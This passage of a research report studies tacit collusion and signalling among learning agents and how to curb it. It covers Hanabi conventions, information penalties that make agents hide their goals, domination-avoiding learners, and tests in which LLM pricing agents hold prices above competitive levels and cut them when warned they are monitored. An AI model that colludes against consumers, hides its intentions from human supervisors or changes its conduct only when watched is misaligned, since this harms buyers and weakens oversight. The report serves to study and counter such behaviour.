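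The most important convention at level 5 was that a hint about a card's colour meant "play it". When the researchers stopped agents from playing such a card immediately, their score fell from 24.10 to 22.07, but the agents often played the card on a later turn instead. The delay made the convention less efficient without removing it. Plays of cards hinted earlier rose from 34% to 66% of the total, and the benefit from extra information in those plays rose from 6.4 to 17.5 percentage points. The overall benefit dropped to 3.5 points only when agents could never play a card if its colour was all they had learned from hints. The score then fell by 5.77.

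Fukushima and Puphal also blocked the eight situations that contributed most to the benefit. When they blocked one at a time, the reductions in score added up to 0.77 points, but blocking all eight together reduced scores by 1.84. The agents apparently coped with a single block by using other moves. Much of the loss was not specific to conventions, since blocking the largest contributor lowered the score by 0.39 points and blocking plays at random just as often lowered it by 0.27.

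These agents had stopped learning, so they could only use habits they already had. Agents that kept learning might find new substitutes and lose less. For example, a rule against sidesteps might lead robots to signal by slowing down.

### Penalizing informative actions

Rather than block particular moves, a designer can penalize any move that gives something away. Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, trained an agent to maximize

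J = E[r] + β × I(A; G | S)

where E[r] is its expected reward and I(A; G | S) is the mutual information between its action A and its goal G, given its current state S. A negative β penalizes actions that reveal the goal, and a positive β rewards them.

In one test, the goal was in the top left or top right corner of a small grid. An agent with a negative β went straight up for as long as it could before turning, which hid its goal without lengthening the journey. The researchers then trained a second agent that had to infer the goal by watching the first. The second agent took about 30% longer to reach the goal than when the first agent had learned to reveal it.

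Hiding can also make the agent less efficient. In a second game, the agent could pick up a key that opened only the correct door or take a longer route to a master key that opened both. With the penalty, it took the longer route from about half of its starting positions.

This penalty targets the second premise without requiring a list of forbidden signals, but the designer has to specify what the agent should hide. If a seller should hide its next price, for example, penalizing any connection between today's price and tomorrow's would also discourage ordinary stable pricing. The penalty also doesn't stop rivals from responding to random moves, since a rival may follow a random price rise even though it reveals no goal.

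A single β also applies to every observer, so a robot that hides its route from competitors hides it from teammates and human supervisors too. Strouse and colleagues suggest that agents trained to share their intentions would be easier for people to understand.

### Learning rules that cannot collude

A more fundamental approach is to use learners that don't count on future responses. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (Nisan and Zerah, 2026) proves that a large class of learning algorithms ends up charging competitive prices.

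An action is *dominated so far* if some alternative would have earned more in nearly every past round. A *domination-avoiding* agent eventually almost never chooses such actions. By the theorem, when every player in a finite game learns this way, they also stop choosing any action that repeated elimination of dominated actions would remove.

In a pricing game, the elimination starts with the highest and lowest prices. A seller charging the highest available price would have earned more with a slightly lower one, whatever its rival charged, so both sellers abandon the highest price. The next price down then becomes the highest in use, and the same reasoning applies to it. Sellers abandon prices that are too low in a similar way. For two identical sellers with the kind of demand Calvano and colleagues used, only prices within two grid steps of the competitive price can remain. In their market,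 where each step is about 0.039, nearly all prices would end up less than a fifth of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

The class includes several standard algorithms, such as some versions of *multiplicative weights*, which choose an action more often the better it has done. An algorithm can qualify even if it remembers the rival's last price and learns separately for each possible value. Q-learners with the same memory do not qualify because they also count the rewards they expect later. A probe is worthwhile only because of a later response, so domination-avoiding agents have no lasting reason to make one, which removes the third premise. The theorem also addresses coupling because it restricts the prices themselves, regardless of how the agents reached them.

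But the result requires every seller to use such an algorithm. A seller might prefer a program that looks ahead, and Nisan and Zerah cite earlier work that found collusive prices when only one seller used a regret-minimizing algorithm. A regulator would also need a strict enough test. Nisan and Zerah constructed learners that charge arbitrarily high prices even though no single fixed price would have earned them more. The audit by Hartline and colleagues uses a stricter test that is sufficient, which checks whether a seller could have done better by replacing its prices one by one. The theorem describes the long run and gives no bound on how long prices take to become competitive, though two of the algorithms reached competitive prices within a million simulated rounds.

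The same short-sightedness would prevent some useful cooperation. In the investment game, keeping one's money always earns slightly more in the current round, so domination-avoiding agents would stop investing even though both would be better off continuing. They could still learn to keep left in the corridor, because which side is better depends on what the other robot does.

### Restraining language-model sellers

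Companies that use language models to set prices may be unable to replace the models' learning method. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, tested measures that leave the model unchanged. Pairs of DeepSeek-V3.1 agents set prices for 300 rounds in the market that Calvano and colleagues designed. The agents had instructions to maximize long-run profit and avoid actions that undermine profitability.

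The first measure was a warning in the instructions that someone was monitoring the market. The second deducted expected damages from each agent's profit:

penalty = φ × X

Here φ is the chance of detection, which rises with the average market price, and X is the overcharge the seller has built up over time. The agents saw their reduced profits but not the formula. The third measure added a seller that chose prices at random around the original competitive level.

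| Measure | Average price | Collusion index (0 = competitive, 1 = monopoly) | Runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.730 | 0.569 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning | 1.582 | 0.242 | 6 of 7 |
| Expected damages | 1.508 | 0.080 | 3 of 7 |
| Random third seller | 1.325 | −0.367 | 0 of 7 |

The last row's index is not directly comparable with the others because adding a third seller lowers the competitive price from 1.47 to about 1.38. With only one model and seven runs per measure, the difference between the warning and the damages may be partly due to chance. Different instructions, which mentioned that undercutting sells more, kept the average price below the competitive level without any of these measures.

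The agents may still have been signaling even though prices fell. Damages grow with the size and length of an overcharge, so a price rise that lasts one round adds little to them. The penalty works mainly by making the high price that might follow less profitable. The random seller made the market harder to read but also took customers from the other two, and Garra could not separate these effects. Noise alone may not be enough, since Garra notes that Fish and colleagues still found high prices among language-model sellers after adding noise to their experiment.

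### Comparing the measures

Limiting individual moves tends to disrupt honest exploration and teamwork, but changing what sellers earn or how they learn can lower prices without the need to identify any signal.

| Measure | Premise it weakens | Cost to honest agents | Evidence from learning agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees and holding times | Agents try such moves often | Experiments and corrections become expensive | Indirect, from message fees in mazes |
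| Hidden, pooled or delayed moves | Others can read them | Teammates lose useful information | Indirect; hiding rivals' prices did not remove the benefit of a permanent partner |
| Noise on moves | Others can read them | More mistakes in every task | Indirect, from studies of exploration |
| Changing partners | Learning keeps the pairing | Teams lose their private conventions | One pricing experiment, with unclear causes |
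| Rewards for price cuts | Responses pay | Less variety and unequal treatment of sellers | Theory and Q-learning simulations |
| Other-play | Learning keeps the pairing | Little in Hanabi | Good for cooperative games |
| Off-belief learning | Others can read them | About 3 points in Hanabi at level 1 | Good for cooperative games; rivals left to future work |
| Information penalties | Others can read them | Detours, and less predictable behaviour | Two small games |
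| Domination-avoiding learners | Responses pay | No cooperation that requires short-term sacrifice | A proof and simulations, if all sellers comply |
| Expected damages | Responses pay | Penalties for sellers with good reasons to charge more | Seven runs with one language model |
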